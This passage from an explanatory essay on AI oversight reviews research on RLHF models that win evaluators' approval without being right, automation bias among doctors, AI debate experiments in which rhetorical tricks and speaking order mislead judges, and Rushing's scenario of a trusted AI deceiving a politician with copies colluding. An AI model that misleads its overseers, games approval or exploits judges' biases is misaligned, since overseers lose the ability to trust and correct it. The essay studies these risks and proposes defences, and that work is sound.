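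Wen and colleagues replied that real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts, so a reward model without the passage is a fair imitation of them. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but not of hiding most of it from the model that had to answer. The original result is best read as evidence of what training on approval does when a model can't find the right answer but can still win approval. This is unusual on easy questions, where being right is the simplest way to please a rater, but it may be more common on hard questions, where oversight is most needed.

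*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study counted misleading language rather than evaluators' mistakes, so it independently supports only part of what Wen and colleagues claimed.

### Doctors and wrong advice

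An AI system can also mislead its overseers even if nobody trained it to win their approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

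| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps overstate the harm from bad advice if good advice improved the other ratings. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes and so do less harm overall, but each mistake might be harder to notice.

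Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to stop it from misleading them. NEJM Clinician summarises *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT gave advice with serious planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave correct advice. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

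Other studies are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually noticed its fabrications and made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, but the 6.5% excludes any that the cardiologists missed.

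*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations. Doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors formed their own judgments instead of simply copying the chatbot's, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error.

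The mixed results make sense if professionals defer mainly when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. A cardiologist can check an AI's claim about a scan against the scan report, but an inexperienced radiologist who is unsure how suspicious a shadow looks has nothing similar to check against. The AI's suggestion may then be the most confident opinion available.

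### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

If overseers can't check an answer themselves, they might find flaws in it with the help of another AI system. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that the truth would win more often even when the judge knew less than the debaters.

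The most impressive result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters had the stories and could quote them, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Judges got 60% of the questions right without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with a debate.

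The table adds two later experiments with human judges. All three used questions with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Subject | With a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Stories hidden from the judges | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | Claims about COVID-19 | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Little-known science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

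Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. A single adviser talked people with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for a debate. Sceptics also did better after debates than with a single adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant.

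Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made the test harder by choosing judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, which is why accuracy began below 50%. The improvement to 58% was statistically significant, but 58% is not far above guessing. With roughly 90 judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 68%.

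Combining several judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after debates reached 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were also more accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Discarding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right. An institution could therefore accept confident judgements and send the remaining cases to experts.

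Debate may also be more reliable than a single adviser as AI becomes more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several draft arguments, an AI judge became more accurate at judging debates but less accurate when a single adviser argued unopposed. They showed this only with AI judges, so it may not hold for people.

### When debate stops helping

For debate to help, the debaters need to know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments, some with AI judges, in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In another, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. But the gap between debaters and judge can also be too large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests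 in which debate was the most successful of several oversight methods, but all of them succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

The facts must also be able to settle the question. Khan and colleagues used only questions that careful readers of the story all answered correctly, and they warn that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested a less clear-cut case, in which 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. The evidence allowed more than one interpretation, and the alternative to the real culprit was the innocent character whom readers most often suspected.

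In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might have less effect. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick.

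Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and only 41% of the time when it spoke second. On average, they did little better than chance. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who cited it may just have been more careful readers, but the result suggests it is worth testing whether instructing judges to concentrate on physical evidence makes them more accurate.

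Debate also looks less useful when compared with a realistic single adviser. Researchers usually make the single adviser wrong half the time, but real systems are right much more often. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave them questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time. Some participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

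After talking to the chatbot, participants got 71% right, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Reading both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory comparison, it did help on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which are the errors an overseer is meant to catch.

### A rare falsehood from a trusted adviser

Wen and colleagues studied systems that were often wrong, but Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, is more worried about one that is nearly always right. Rushing imagines a politician whose AI system gives surprising but excellent advice for months. Then it falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think tank report and the politician's own staff seem to confirm this, but both rely on the same AI. In Rushing's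 scenario, the politician was "never even going to try" to resist the lie.

The argument has three steps:

1. An adviser that is usually right earns trust.
2. Distrusting it is costly, because people who ignore good advice fall behind those who follow it.
3. So when the adviser occasionally says something false, nobody examines it.

There is good evidence that people trust an adviser more after it has given correct advice. Radiologists in Dratsch's study followed many wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants often deferred to an adviser with a perfect record. But those who never learned whether the advice was right also trusted it, so a good record may not be necessary for trust.

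Even a skilled judge can make more mistakes by distrusting an AI system than by accepting all its answers. Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. An overseer whose verdicts are correct 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, would catch 44 of the 50 wrong answers but also reject 114 of the right ones. Including the 6 wrong answers missed, that makes 120 mistakes, compared with 50 for someone who accepts everything. The overseer is still worth having if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (114 ÷ 44).

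But overseers can save their strictest checks for the decisions with the highest stakes. Rushing is right that a lie from a trusted system looks like the rest of its advice, so waiting for something suspicious won't work. The stakes of a decision are much easier to see. A politician could accept the AI's edits to a speech without checking them and still insist on independent evidence before firing anyone. Because such decisions are rare, the extra checking would be a small burden. It would be a larger one where every decision is serious, as in a hospital, or where a rival gains from acting an hour earlier.

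The final step, that nobody examines the falsehood, does not always hold, since the cardiologists who reviewed AMIE's work noticed most of its fabrications. But examining a falsehood does not always expose it. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question. The freelancers first saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, their accuracy was about 74%, and they had become more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

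Rushing's politician has a harder task than these freelancers, because the sources available for checking also depend on the AI. Listeners in 1938 who phoned a friend about the Martians had the same problem on a smaller scale. Rushing deliberately assumes the worst case, in which a very capable AI is trying to deceive people and its copies work together. The argument describes how such a deception could succeed, but doesn't show that it is likely. Rushing also limits the claim to falsehoods that are only somewhat surprising, and doubts that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

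### Would a rival AI expose the lie?

Competing AI systems might catch one another's lies. Rushing considers this a real source of hope but points out that a rival would have to be motivated to expose the lie and in a position to see it and report it. The debate experiments can't show whether rivals would meet these conditions, because researchers assigned the debaters to opposite sides and gave both of them the evidence.

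Even if a rival system did speak up, the politician might not respond well. Rushing suggests that people might lose trust in both systems, dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake or side with whichever system they already preferred. Total confusion seems less likely, since judges in all three debate experiments in the table became more accurate after hearing both sides. But those judges had not dealt with either debater before.

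The effect of speaking order is also a bad sign, because an adviser that someone consults every day will usually speak first and a rival's correction will come second. Liu and colleagues measured the effect within a single short debate, so it might be weaker or stronger when the two messages come days apart. An institution could reduce the problem by asking both systems the same question before anyone sees either answer. This would be practical for a few important decisions, and it would work only if the two systems didn't share a mistake or a motive to deceive.

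### Proofs that nobody has to find convincing

For some work, overseers can avoid persuasion altogether. Suppose an AI system produces a 200-page proof that a mathematical conjecture is false. Mathematicians could spend months looking for a mistake and still miss it. But if the proof passes Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, they can accept it without judging whether the argument is convincing.

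Lean is a program that checks proofs. The author has to write every step in a precise formal language, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A confident tone, a long explanation or a perfect track record makes no difference. In the earlier formula for updating beliefs, the chance that Lean accepts a false proof is close to zero, so its acceptance is overwhelming evidence that the proof is correct, even if the author is a known liar. Someone who can't follow the proof benefits as much as an expert, like newspaper readers who once benefited from photographers' norms without knowing about them.

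People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. That requires expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can study it for as long as they like.

Testing a program gives overseers only partial protection, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran the programs instead of relying on an explanation, but some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. The full benchmark had 34 tests per problem on average. A proof that a program meets its specification would cover every input, but it would not reveal whether the specification left out something that users needed.

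Most of what overseers judge has no formal specification. Liu and colleagues note that evaluating a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer, and the same is true of a diagnosis or a policy. But a program can often check part of the case. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker stopped debaters from passing off invented quotations as real, though it couldn't determine which answer was right. A program couldn't determine whether the longtime adviser to Rushing's politician was loyal, but it could establish whether the emails that supposedly proved disloyalty had ever passed through the office's mail server. The politician would then have to judge only what the emails meant.
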